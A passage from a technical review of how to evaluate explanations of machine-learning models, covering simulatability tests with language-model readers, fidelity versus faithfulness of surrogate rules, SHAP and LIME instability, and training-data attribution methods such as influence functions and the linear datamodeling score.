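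On XSTest, the calculated fidelity of GloVE's rules was 0.74 for one guardrail and 0.60 for another, compared with 0.52 and 0.63 for GELPE's. If participants were predicting the first guardrail, GloVE led by 22 percentage points in calculated fidelity but by only two when people applied the rules. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules. Again, nobody made predictions without rules, and random guessing would be right half the time.

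Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, used language models as both writers and readers, and their design does include a baseline. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees. Each tree used between one and four of ten named fields, such as the attributes of a car that the model had to decide whether to buy. The test has three steps:

1. Run the trained model on ten random inputs and record its answers.
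2. Give these to GPT-5.1, which writes a decision rule in words.
3. Give the rule to GPT-4.1, which applies it to the other 90 inputs.

In one version, GPT-5.1 also saw the trained model's short reason for each of its ten answers. Zhong and colleagues had trained some of the models to give the correct reasons, some to cite fields the tree did not use, and some to give no reasons. When prompted for reasons, the models trained to give none produced mostly empty or invented ones.

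| Reasons the model was trained to give | Accuracy, ten answers only | Accuracy, ten answers with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Wrong | 75.0% | 73.1% |

Correct reasons raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, while wrong reasons lowered it by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The wrong reasons may have had little effect because GPT-5.1 could check them against the ten answers, but it still mentioned the irrelevant fields more often than expected by chance.

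The baseline in this table already includes a written rule, so the table measures only what the reasons add. The closest comparison for the rule itself is a program that copies the answer of the most similar of the ten inputs. For the models trained without reasons, this program was right 65% of the time, about ten percentage points below GPT-4.1 with a rule. But for trees with four fields, the written rules were right only 57% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would be right for 50 to 60% of inputs, so these rules were close to useless.

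Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any additional signal can help an ideal reader. The gain in accuracy is at most

√(I/2)

where I is the information that the signal provides about f's output beyond everything the reader already has. A rule derived only from examples that the reader can see provides no such information, so an ideal reader gains nothing from it. Real readers can still gain, because a rule is easier to use than a pile of examples. The benefit of a dataset-level explanation therefore depends on who reads it.

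### When readers can predict the model anyway

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi et al., 2025) introduces a test of whether descriptions of a text classifier help language models predict its outputs. Each description lists the concepts that matter most for each class, such as groups of words associated with surgeons. The concepts come from the classifier's internal activations, so these are not black-box explanations, but the same test works for any description of a whole model.

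The reader sees the task and the description, then in most versions some examples with the classifier's outputs, and finally new texts without explanations or outputs. The baseline is the same prompt without the description. The classifier misclassifies half of the selected texts, so a reader who always gives the true class scores only 50%.

With the real class names, the descriptions made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", the descriptions clearly improved the predictions. They suspect that with real names, GPT-4o-mini solved the classification task itself and ignored the descriptions.

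Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, investigated this suspicion with four other language models as readers. On several datasets, readers given only the task description and the class names agreed with the classifier on more than 70% of texts. Even a reader that correctly labeled every text the classifier got right would need to reproduce 40% of the classifier's errors to reach this score. The readers therefore shared some of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its outputs.

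The content of the descriptions often made little difference to readers' predictions. For an occupation classifier, one method described "dentist" by words that counted against the class, such as "professor" and "faculty", and another by words that counted for it, such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Readers' agreement averaged 0.712 whichever description they were given. On film reviews, they gave the true sentiment almost every time, whatever the prompt contained. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

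Explanations produced small gains for three of the four readers, most clearly on a difficult task with labels such as "anger" and "annoyance". A baseline removes the readers' prior knowledge from the score, but it can't show why a gain is small: the explanation may be useless, or the reader may not have used it. Hidden rules chosen at random, like those of Zhong and colleagues, largely avoid the problem of prior knowledge because nobody can know them beforehand.

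Even when an explanation does improve readers' predictions, the improvement may come from information that is true of many models. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), language models predicted their own behaviour on a set of test questions, and their answers scored 0.24 against their measured behaviour. The score was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when other models' answers about themselves were used to predict the target model. A reader could therefore predict a model fairly well from a description of a different one. A useful control would give some readers an explanation of another model that does the same task.

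Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) test for this kind of specific information differently in *Report Cards*. A language model summarizes another model's strengths and weaknesses on a topic, based on many of its answers. A reader then gets summaries of two models, along with both models' answers to three new questions, and has to match them, so a description that fits both models equally well doesn't help. On seven academic topics, readers made the right match 62 to 75% of the time, but a simple rule that assigned the better set of answers to the model with the higher overall score was right 61 to 72% of the time. Readers never beat this rule by more than three percentage points, so most of the summaries' value on these topics could have come from showing which model was stronger.

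### When the explanation reveals the answer

An explanation for a single output can reveal that output, which inflates simulatability just as it inflates consistency. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns about this leak and uses only explanations that point to parts of the input. Poché and colleagues avoid it by showing no explanations during the final predictions. Dataset-level explanations are less prone to this leak, provided that whoever writes them has no access to the test outputs.

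They can still leak in other ways. Hiding the class names forces readers to work out what "Class_0" means, and a description may reveal it. In their later study, Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only links each anonymous label to its real name, for example "Class_0" to "surgeon", with no information about how the classifier works. It scored higher than every genuine method. Part of the gain in the original anonymous test may therefore have come from decoding the labels rather than understanding the classifier.

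They recommend including this uninformative explanation as a baseline in every anonymous test. If a method can't beat it, there is no reason to think the method explains the classifier. But the baseline doesn't show how much of a method's score comes from decoding. Removing the class names from the descriptions wouldn't solve this problem either, because related words such as "operation" and "scalpel" would reveal the same class.

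Writing style may also reveal which model gave an answer. On questions about AI risk, Yang and colleagues found that readers matched models more accurately from a few sample answers than from summaries (0.90 versus 0.74 on one set). Many of the answers contained characteristic phrases that identified the model. When the researchers removed the models' reasoning and kept only the final choices, readers did better with the summaries than with the samples. This controls well for style, but it also removes any reasoning that a faithful summary might have described.

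### Can language models stand in for people?

Language models make much larger experiments possible. The main experiment in *ConSim* covered 24,560 settings and cost about seven dollars. The same explanation method ranked first with three different language models, and the rest of the ranking was largely the same. However, Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

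A language model can apply a long list of rules to thousands of inputs without getting tired, so testing with one may not reveal the difficulties that people had with GloVE's rules. Results also vary between language models. In the later study by Poché and colleagues, explanations made one of the four language models worse at predicting the black-box model's outputs. None of the four had more than 15 billion parameters or used step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

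Research on explanations of single answers shows that an explanation's effect can depend on who reads it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models' explanations of their own answers raised other models' accuracy in predicting them by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes, and compared readers who saw a conversation and an explanation with readers who saw only the conversation. Ordinary explanations didn't help any of its five readers. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones worse at predicting, a difference that an average over all five would have hidden. The stronger readers did worse because these explanations were confident, specific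 and often wrong.

Language models are therefore best suited to narrowing down a long list of explanation methods before a study with people. That study needs to be larger than the ones above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% without explanations to 70% with them, it needs about 360 answers in each condition. If each person answers ten questions, that means about 36 people per condition, or more if some people are consistently better at the task than others.

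## Can an explanation predict well and still give the wrong reasons?

Yes. A fidelity score compares outputs on a sample of inputs, and many different functions can produce the same outputs on that sample. For example, if two features usually occur together, a surrogate that relies on one of them can closely match a model that relies on the other.

### A model that uses A and an explanation that names B

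Suppose that f approves a loan whenever the applicant has feature A, and ignores everything else. The explanation is the rule "approve if the applicant has B". The two features occur like this among 100 applicants:

| | Has B | Lacks B |
|---|---|---|
| Has A | 48 | 2 |
| Lacks A | 3 | 47 |

The rule agrees with f on 48 + 47 = 95 of the 100 applicants, so its fidelity is 0.95. But the reason it gives is wrong for all 100.

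If we toss a fair coin for each applicant to decide whether the application lists B, change nothing else, and run f again, the agreement between f and a rule based on B falls to about 0.5, because the coin matches A half the time whether or not the applicant has A. A rule based on A would still agree with f every time.

None of f's outputs changes when B does, which shows directly that f ignores B for these applicants. If f instead required both A and B, the rule's fidelity would fall from 0.97 to about 0.75, even though B matters to f. A drop in fidelity therefore shows that something is wrong or missing in the explanation, and the changes in f's outputs help show what.

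Fitting can produce a surrogate that uses B instead of A if A is not among the features available to the surrogate, or if f uses A in a way that the surrogate cannot express. For example, a linear formula can't represent a curved effect of age, so it may give weight to another feature that correlates with the part it misses.

### Inputs that break the correlation

The coin test needs inputs on which A and B differ, and real data may already contain some. On the five applicants who have only one of the features, the rule based on A is always right and the rule based on B is always wrong. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 1,000 applicants to find 50 like them. If A and B never differ in real data, that data can't distinguish the two rules, and the evaluator has to make artificial inputs.

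These inputs become more unusual as the correlation gets stronger, which is also when the test matters most. Burger added random noise to pairs of measurements from a breast cancer dataset and counted how many of the results lay unusually far from real data. Mean radius and mean perimeter have a correlation of about 0.998, and independent noise made 66% of the results unusual. Noise that preserved the correlation made only 12% unusual, but it moves both measurements together and so hardly helps to tell them apart. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of about 0.31, both kinds of noise made about 7% of the results unusual.

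The wrong reason matters in practice when someone could encounter, or create, an input that has one feature without the other. For example, income and postcode usually go together, but two people with the same income can live in different postcodes. In contrast, a cell nucleus with a small radius and a very long perimeter hardly exists. The output of f for such an input still shows which measurement f responds to, but it reveals little about how f behaves on real patients, for whom the two explanations make nearly the same predictions.

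### Different explanations with the same score

If two rules give different labels for 1% of inputs, their label agreement with f can differ by at most one percentage point, or three inputs in a test set of 300, whatever features they use. If features A and B always have the same value, the formulas A, B and ½A + ½B have the same outputs and therefore the same scores. A penalty on squared weights would select ½A + ½B, but f might still use only A.

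Burger measured how much this matters using census data. Burger used LIME's fitting procedure to explain the outputs of a six-feature random forest for 250 people. Burger fitted the reference explanations to samples of complete records of similar people, then refitted them on a second such sample and on samples with some columns shuffled, which breaks the links between features.

| Sample used for fitting | Mean squared error on new records | Top feature differs from the reference |
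|---|---|---|
| Complete records (reference) | 0.00642 | – |
| Complete records, drawn again | 0.00642 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.00641 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.00658 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.00656 | 20.4% |

The errors are almost the same, but the most important feature changes for up to a fifth of the people. Some of these changes may occur because two features are nearly tied, and explanations with the same average error can still have different errors for each person. Even so, the error column gives no reason to prefer one explanation's top feature to another's. Burger adds that neither set of weights is automatically wrong, because linear formulas can capture different aspects of a model with curves and interactions.

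Using LIME's own sampling method changed the top feature for 90% of the people. This is weaker evidence of non-uniqueness because the error was also more than twice as large, so those explanations could be rejected on fidelity alone.

SHAP can give different reasons for the same output even when its settings don't change. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rejects a loan applicant. One SHAP run ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another run on the same model and applicant ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Both sets of weights reproduce f's output for this applicant, so comparing outputs can't settle which ranking to believe. Hwang and colleagues also found such disagreements when the model was highly confident.

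*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the statistical term non-identifiability for cases in which several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well. It distinguishes this from estimation error, which is the variation between samples and runs. Larger samples reduce estimation error but can't resolve non-identifiability. *ExplainReduce* benefits from this lack of uniqueness when it shortens a long list of explanations, but chance may partly determine which features appear in the explanations it keeps.

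### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations fitted to a black box "must be wrong", because nobody would need the black box if a readable surrogate matched it everywhere. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Users don't know when it is wrong, so Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

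In the loan example, this argument covers only the five applicants whose outputs the rule gets wrong. If A and B always coincided, the argument would not apply at all, but the explanation would be just as misleading. Many users can also accept a known error rate.

Rudin's better argument for the other 95 applicants is that a surrogate can behave almost identically to f while using completely different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate based on race could imitate such a model fairly well.

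Rudin thinks this may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the weight on race in ProPublica's model may only reflect what that model failed to capture about the other features. Her argument weakens ProPublica's evidence but doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race.

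Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This would solve much of the problem in the loan example, because applicants with B do usually get approved, even though B is not the reason f approves them.

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would replace the black box with a model that people can read. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. That is a strong reason not to buy a black box for this task, but it is less helpful to an outsider who has to examine one that someone else already uses.

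### Explanations and misplaced trust

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed that an explanation with perfect fidelity can omit features the model uses, and that misleading explanations can greatly increase experts' trust in a model they would otherwise reject.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) found a limit to this effect among less specialised users. The 327 participants judged whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with labels from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants also saw four highlighted words per tweet, either the words that mattered most to the classifier or random ones.

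The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, and good explanations did not make people trust the bad classifier. Random highlights reduced trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy, but genuine highlights did not. Both kinds reduced trust in the best classifier.

These results are reassuring only when users can check the outputs themselves. Anyone who reads the tweets can see that a classifier with 3% accuracy is usually wrong. But an accurate model that relies on a forbidden feature makes no such obvious mistakes, and a person who judges it from its explanation alone has nothing to check the explanation against.

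### Faithfulness by degree

Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that explanations are never perfectly faithful, but draw a different conclusion. Every approximation loses information, so a critic can always find an input where it fails. They consider it unproductive to produce one such counterexample after another, and call for ways to tell when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

The loan example shows that such a grade can't be based on outputs alone. The rule based on B scores 0.95 on outputs, but it deserves no credit for the feature it names, because changing B doesn't change f. The formula 0.7A + 0.3B would deserve partial credit. Changing A moves this formula by 0.7 and f by 1, but changing B also moves the formula by 0.3. Faithfulness can therefore be graded by degree, as long as the scale measures what f responds to.

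Using fidelity to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. The example also violates this assumption. If a second model approves every applicant with B, and A and B always coincide, the two models make identical decisions for different reasons. The rule based on B has a fidelity of 1 for both models, but it correctly explains only the second.

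An explanation can also help people judge a model's answers even if it gives the wrong reasons for them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and so judge the answers more accurately, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

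Some philosophers defend approximate explanations by comparing them to idealisations in science. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) points out that scientific models have not traditionally had to be strictly true, and sets out to separate idealisation from deceptive explanation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts approximate explanations in science if researchers acknowledge their limits and test them rigorously.

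The comparison with the ideal gas law supports some surrogates more than others. The law ignores the forces between molecules, but within known limits it correctly predicts what happens when someone compresses a gas. A linear formula that slightly misjudges the effect of A is a similar simplification. But the rule based on B wrongly predicts what happens when someone changes B, so it would fail the kind of test Oh requires.

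### When prediction is enough

Some users don't need the reasons. A bank deciding how many staff to assign to approved loans can use the rule based on B, even though f uses A, because the rule predicts 51 approvals when f makes 50.

Oh and Jin (2026) draw a similar distinction for scientific models in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They accept that a model's reliable predictions can justify believing its outputs, but deny that those predictions can justify claims about how the world produces the outcomes. The same distinction applies between a surrogate and f. A good record of predicting f is a reason to rely on the surrogate's next prediction, but not to conclude that f uses the features the surrogate names.

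Accurate prediction is not enough for a rejected applicant who asks what to change, because acquiring B would not affect the decision. It is also not enough for an auditor who has to find out whether f uses a forbidden feature, because an auditor relying on the rule would wrongly suspect B and miss A.

Even users who only want predictions depend on the correlation staying the same, and publishing the explanation can change it. Suppose all 50 rejected applicants learn the rule, acquire B and apply again. The rule now predicts approval for all of them, but f still rejects them, so fidelity falls from 0.95 to 0.48. Other kinds of distribution shift can also lower fidelity, even if no one acts on the explanation.

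### Planting a rule in advance

Researchers can check reasons directly if they know what a model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a way to do this for text classifiers:

1. Add known words to the training texts as shortcuts to the correct label.
2. Train the model and verify that it uses them.
3. Check whether the explanation method ranks these words near the top.

The second step is essential. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the labels in the data from those that influence the trained model. If researchers generate labels from feature A but the model learns to use feature B, an explanation that names B is faithful, but a test without the second step would mark it as wrong.

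The planted data should also contain correlated features. If A and B are independent, confusing them lowers fidelity so much that the mistake would show up in the ordinary score.

Zhong and colleagues also planted rules, in the form of hidden decision trees. They trained the rules into the models' parameters instead of writing them in the prompt, because an explanation method could have found them there. They acknowledge that this setting is less realistic, but argue that negative results are still informative, because a method that struggles with a simple rule is unlikely to succeed with a real model. Success with a planted rule is harder to generalise, since real models may combine features in ways that no planted rule does.

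### Changing one feature at a time

With a real model, an evaluator can change one feature, keep the others fixed and see whether f's output changes as the explanation predicts. For the car data, one could change each four-cylinder car to six cylinders and run the model again. This would test the claim that cylinders hardly matter in the European group better than the correlation that Gao and colleagues report. The results would need some caution, because engine size would stay the same and a six-cylinder car with a small engine is unusual.

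This test can miss features that substitute for each other. Suppose f approves anyone with A or B, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the test suggests that f uses neither, even though removing both leads to a rejection.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) measured this problem with planted rules in six decision models. When any one of several trigger words was enough to activate a rule, removing one word at a time gave rankings where only 64 to 66% of the top words were real triggers. Two SHAP methods reached 97 to 99%. SHAP considers combinations of features, so in the loan example it would give A and B half the credit each, relative to an application with neither. Considering combinations doesn't always work, though. LIME also removes several words at once, and it reached only 49% in one of these tests.

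Evaluating every combination of features also takes a lot of computation. Twenty features that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations, so SHAP usually relies on random samples of them. This can make its rankings vary between runs, as they did for the rejected loan applicant.

### Fitting the explanation again

Refitting an explanation on new samples is the easiest check, because it requires neither a planted rule nor unrealistic inputs. If the top feature keeps changing, a user should not base an argument on any one version. In Burger's experiment, a single redraw would have produced a different top feature for 8% of the people.

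Agreement between the fits proves much less. If A is missing from the features the surrogate can use, B will appear as the reason in every refit. Hwang and colleagues found stable but questionable explanations in practice with SHAP, which needs background records to fill in features it treats as absent. Summarising these records with K-means made SHAP's results vary less between runs, but the results could differ sharply from those obtained with the full training data as background.

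A stricter check is to refit the explanation without the feature it names. If fidelity stays at least as high when B is removed and A is available, the score was never a reason to name B. If A is not available, removing B lowers fidelity to about 0.5, so B looks indispensable even though f never uses it. Running f on the same applications with B changed would reveal the mistake.

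## Do the groups show which training data caused an output?

Each group in a dataset-level explanation consists of training examples, but the explanation describes how f treats inputs like those examples, not whether they caused its output. If a new car gets the formula for Japanese cars with small displacement, those cars in the training data are not necessarily the reason for its predicted mileage. We can test whether the formula describes f's behavior by keeping f fixed and comparing the two on new inputs. To test whether the cars caused the prediction, we have to remove them from the training data and train the model again.

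A high score on new inputs is not evidence that the groups show which training data caused an output. Suppose f is a straight line fitted by least squares to the training inputs −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, whose true values are twice the input. The explanation has one group for the negative inputs and one for the positive inputs, both with the formula 2x, and its R² is 1. The positive group's formula predicts f's outputs on positive inputs perfectly, but if we remove that group's examples and refit the line, those outputs stay the same.

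An output can also depend on examples from another group. If someone records the value for −3 as 6 instead of −6, the fitted line becomes about 0.71x + 2, and the output for 3 drops from 6 to 4.1. An explanation that gives the new formula for both groups still has an R² of 1, even though the error at 3 comes from a wrong value in the negative group.

### One partition, two tests

In *PALM*, Krishnan and Wu (2017) tested the same groups in both ways. Their surrogate uses a decision tree to divide the training data into groups and fits a separate model to each. With 16 groups, its outputs matched the black-box model's more than 90% of the time on both a dataset of film descriptions and one of payments to medical researchers.

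To test whether a group caused an output, the researchers took inputs that the black-box model got wrong and found the group for each one. They then flipped 25% of the labels outside the group, retrained the model and checked whether its prediction changed. It changed in at most 1% of trials. When they kept the nearest neighbours or a K-means cluster intact instead of the group, it changed in up to 5%, and when they kept a random set of examples, it changed in about 25%.

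This is better evidence about causes than the 90% agreement, but it covers only ten wrong predictions. It also shows only that errors in the rest of the data hardly matter while the group is intact, not what would happen without the group.

### Leaving out a group

Training-data attribution estimates how f's outputs would change if given training examples were removed and the model retrained. For a group, the most direct method is to do exactly that. The leave-group-out effect is

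(average output after training on all the data) − (average output after training without the group)

The averages are over repeated training runs, because the initial weights and the order of the data are usually random.

These effects do not simply add up. Suppose groups A and B are duplicates, and the model needs only one of them to give an output of 1:

| Groups in the training data | Output |
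|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula a + b − ab for the output when two groups are redundant, where a and b are 1 if the corresponding group is present and 0 if it is absent. Removing either group alone doesn't change the output, so each gets a score of 0. Removing both changes the output by 1, so the merged group gets a score of 1, even though the separate scores add up to 0.

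Merging can therefore raise this kind of fidelity, even though a merged surrogate has to fit more varied inputs. But merging can also lower it. If group C raises an output by 1 and group D lowers it by 1, the merged group has a score of 0, which is correct for removing both groups but off by 1 for removing only C.

### The linear datamodeling score

Testing every combination of examples is impossible, so researchers usually test random subsets. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, which *TRAK* (2023) introduced:

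1. Use the attribution method to give every training example a score for one test input.
2. Draw random subsets of the training data, often containing half of the examples.
3. Predict the model's output for each subset by adding up the scores of its members.
4. Train the model on each subset, usually several times, and average its outputs on the test input.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many test inputs.

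A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order. The score doesn't depend on the size of the effects, so multiplying every attribution by 100 leaves it unchanged.

*Daunce* (2025) points out that the measure assumes attributions are additive. For the duplicate groups, the additive formula with the lowest squared error over the four combinations gives A and B scores of 0.5 each. These scores correctly predict the drop from removing both groups, but they predict a drop of 0.5 from removing either one from the full data, when the true drop is 0. The formula's predictions still have a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true outputs over the four combinations. The leave-group-out scores of 0 and 0 correctly predict the effect of each single removal, but they predict the same output for every combination, so they can't rank the combinations.

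Random subsets of examples also rarely leave out a whole group. If a training set contains ten copies of an example, a random half leaves out all ten only about once in 1,000 draws, and it practically never leaves out a whole group of 100 examples. A high score over such subsets is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a whole group were removed. Sampling whole groups avoids this problem. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024), for example, includes or excludes all of a contributor's data together.

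### Generalized Group Data Attribution

Calculating attributions for every example is expensive. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, reduce the cost by attributing to groups from the start. Their framework has two components:

- a partition, which puts every training example in exactly one group
- a property function, which turns a trained model into the number to be explained, such as its loss on one test input or its accuracy on a whole test set

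With n examples in k groups, leaving out one group at a time requires training k + 1 models instead of n + 1. For 50,000 images in groups of 64, that is about 780 models instead of 50,001.

Most practical methods avoid retraining by using influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example from the gradient of its loss, meaning the direction and rate at which the loss changes with the model's weights. Apart from sign and scale, the influence of a group is

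(gradient of the property)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (sum of the gradients of the group's losses)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A computer can calculate the summed gradient for a group in one batch, in roughly the time it takes for a single example. The cost of this step therefore depends on the number of groups, until a group becomes too large for one batch.

This influence is exactly the sum of the members' individual influences. Grouping saves time here but doesn't reveal interactions. If two duplicate groups each had an influence near 0, their merged influence would also be near 0. The merged score of 1 in the example comes from retraining without both groups.

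Ley and colleagues compared four ways of forming groups: at random, or with K-means on the raw features, on the model's internal representations, or on gradients at its last layer before classification. Gradient groups worked best. The most important random group of 64 contained roughly equal numbers of examples with positive and negative individual scores, while the most important gradient group contained only positive ones. Forming gradient groups requires access to the model's internals and a calculation for every example, so the computation for this step still grows with n.

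The paper reports speed-ups of up to 10 to 50 times, depending on the setting. Its main measure of fidelity is the model's test accuracy after removing the 1, 5, 10 or 20% of examples ranked most important and retraining. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the results were about the same for group sizes of 1, 4, 16 and 64. This test shows whether the top-ranked examples matter together, but not whether a group's score predicts the effect of removing that group.

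The results of a second test vary more with group size. Ley and colleagues flipped some of the training labels, trained a model, and then checked the examples in the lowest-scoring groups first. The table shows how early they found the wrong labels using gradient groups. Checking in random order would score 0.5. TracIn is an influence function without the matrix H, and Fisher and LiSSA approximate H⁻¹ in two different ways.

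| Data and method | Size 1 | Size 4 | Size 16 | Size 64 | Size 256 | Seconds, size 1 and 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.707 | 558, 24 |
| CIFAR-10, Fisher | 0.630 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.573 | 0.569 | 497, 35 |
| CIFAR-10, LiSSA | 0.656 | 0.657 | 0.661 | 0.678 | 0.685 | 835, 447 |
| Handwritten digits, TracIn | 0.637 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.529 | 208, 6 |
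| Questions and answers, Fisher | 0.667 | 0.695 | 0.684 | 0.605 | 0.508 | 2,207, 135 |
| Credit applications, LiSSA | 0.650 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.621 | 0.620 | 18, 10 |

Groups of 16 reduce performance only slightly in most of these cases and sometimes improve it. With groups of 256, performance on the digits and the questions is close to chance. Grouping speeds up LiSSA less than twofold because LiSSA spends most of its time approximating H⁻¹, a step that grouping doesn't make faster.

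Ley and colleagues also removed the examples ranked least important, which should do little harm. After they removed 75% of CIFAR-10 this way, accuracy was 87.5% with groups of 1,024 and 74.4% with individual scores. On the credit data, a logistic regression reached 71.6% with groups of 256 but only 47.9% with individual scores, which is worse than random guessing. The individual scores are therefore a weak baseline. The results don't include random removal, so they don't show whether the groups are good at finding unimportant data or only less harmful than the individual scores.

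### Do summed influences predict the effect of removing a group?

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, had already compared predicted and actual effects directly. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They made most of the groups coherent, for example by clustering similar examples, because removing such groups should change the model most. They then removed each group, retrained the model and compared the actual change with the change predicted by the group's influence.

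The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99. Influence usually underestimated the size of the effect, often by a lot, so it was much better at ranking groups than at predicting how far an output would move. For naturally occurring groups, each made up of the examples one crowdworker wrote for a language dataset, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.86.

Their analysis also shows how the method can fail. For a linear classifier with two classes, removing several copies of one training example changes the output by approximately

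influence / (1 − s)

where s is the share of the information about the relevant combination of weights that comes from those copies. If s is 0.1, the actual effect is 1.1 times the predicted one, but if s is 0.9 it is ten times as large. With two duplicate groups, s is about 0.5 for either one and close to 1 for both together, so the predictions are worst when no other data can replace what was removed. Two groups with the same influence can therefore have very different effects.

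Koh and colleagues do not know why the correlations on real data were so much better than this theory guarantees. They tested only binary and multiclass logistic regressions, and they leave open whether neural networks behave the same way. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) included neural networks in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. They added a term for interactions between pairs of examples, and their estimates matched the effects of removing groups substantially better than summed influences did in all six combinations of dataset and model.

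Heidari and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by assuming that the effects of groups add up. They trained small transformers to chain arithmetic steps, deliberately including several interchangeable groups that taught each step. After observing 1,024 subsets of the 24 groups, an additive model had a normalised squared error of 0.669 on new subsets, while their best model with interactions had 0.071. When they removed all the groups that taught one step, the error in the predicted change was about half as large with interactions (1.395 compared with 2.741). The gap was much smaller when they fine-tuned a language model on facts about sport and music, where including interactions raised R² from 0.579 to 0.668. Additive scores may be adequate for some training sets, but only a test on the data in question can show this.

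### Noise from training

Training the same model twice on the same data can produce different outputs, which makes the linear datamodeling score too low. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that for ordinary (Pearson) correlation

measured score = true score / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance caused by training randomness divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. They estimated λ for three models. The last two columns apply the formula to a perfect attribution method:

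| Data and model | λ | Perfect method, one run per subset | Perfect method, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Questions and answers, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Testing more subsets doesn't remove this error, and the usual confidence intervals don't reveal it. For instance, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) calculates its intervals by resampling the subsets, which shows how much the score varies but not that it is too low. A score of 0.6 on CIFAR-10 can't be compared with 0.6 on WikiText-2. But the noise affects competing methods on the same data in much the same way, so their ranking is more reliable than their scores.

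Inaccurate attributions can be a bigger problem than noise. On WikiText-2, with five runs per subset, an influence method called EK-FAC had a rank correlation of 0.464. Correcting for noise would raise this only to about 0.48, so most of the shortfall comes from the attributions.

Using few subsets also biases the rank correlation. When the true correlation is 0.5 and the outputs are normally distributed, the average estimate from four subsets is about 0.41. Vary and colleagues correct both errors. They estimate the noise from at least two runs per subset and subtract it, and they use an unbiased formula for the rank correlation. The noise correction reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs.

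The value of λ for CIFAR-10 implies that a typical output depends more on randomness in training than on which half of the data the model saw. The linear datamodeling score is based on the average output of many retrained models, so even an attribution with a perfect score wouldn't fully explain why one particular model f gave a certain output.

### Retraining tests on language models

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study a single training run instead in *dattri-LLM*. They trained three existing language models further on 512 short text sequences. They repeated the training 50 times with the same random seed, leaving out one sequence each time, and recorded how the loss changed on 64 new sequences. The table shows the average rank correlation between these changes and the attributions. AdamW-influence tracks an example's effect through the later training steps, using either full gradients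 or ten random samples of 8,192 gradient entries per layer.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
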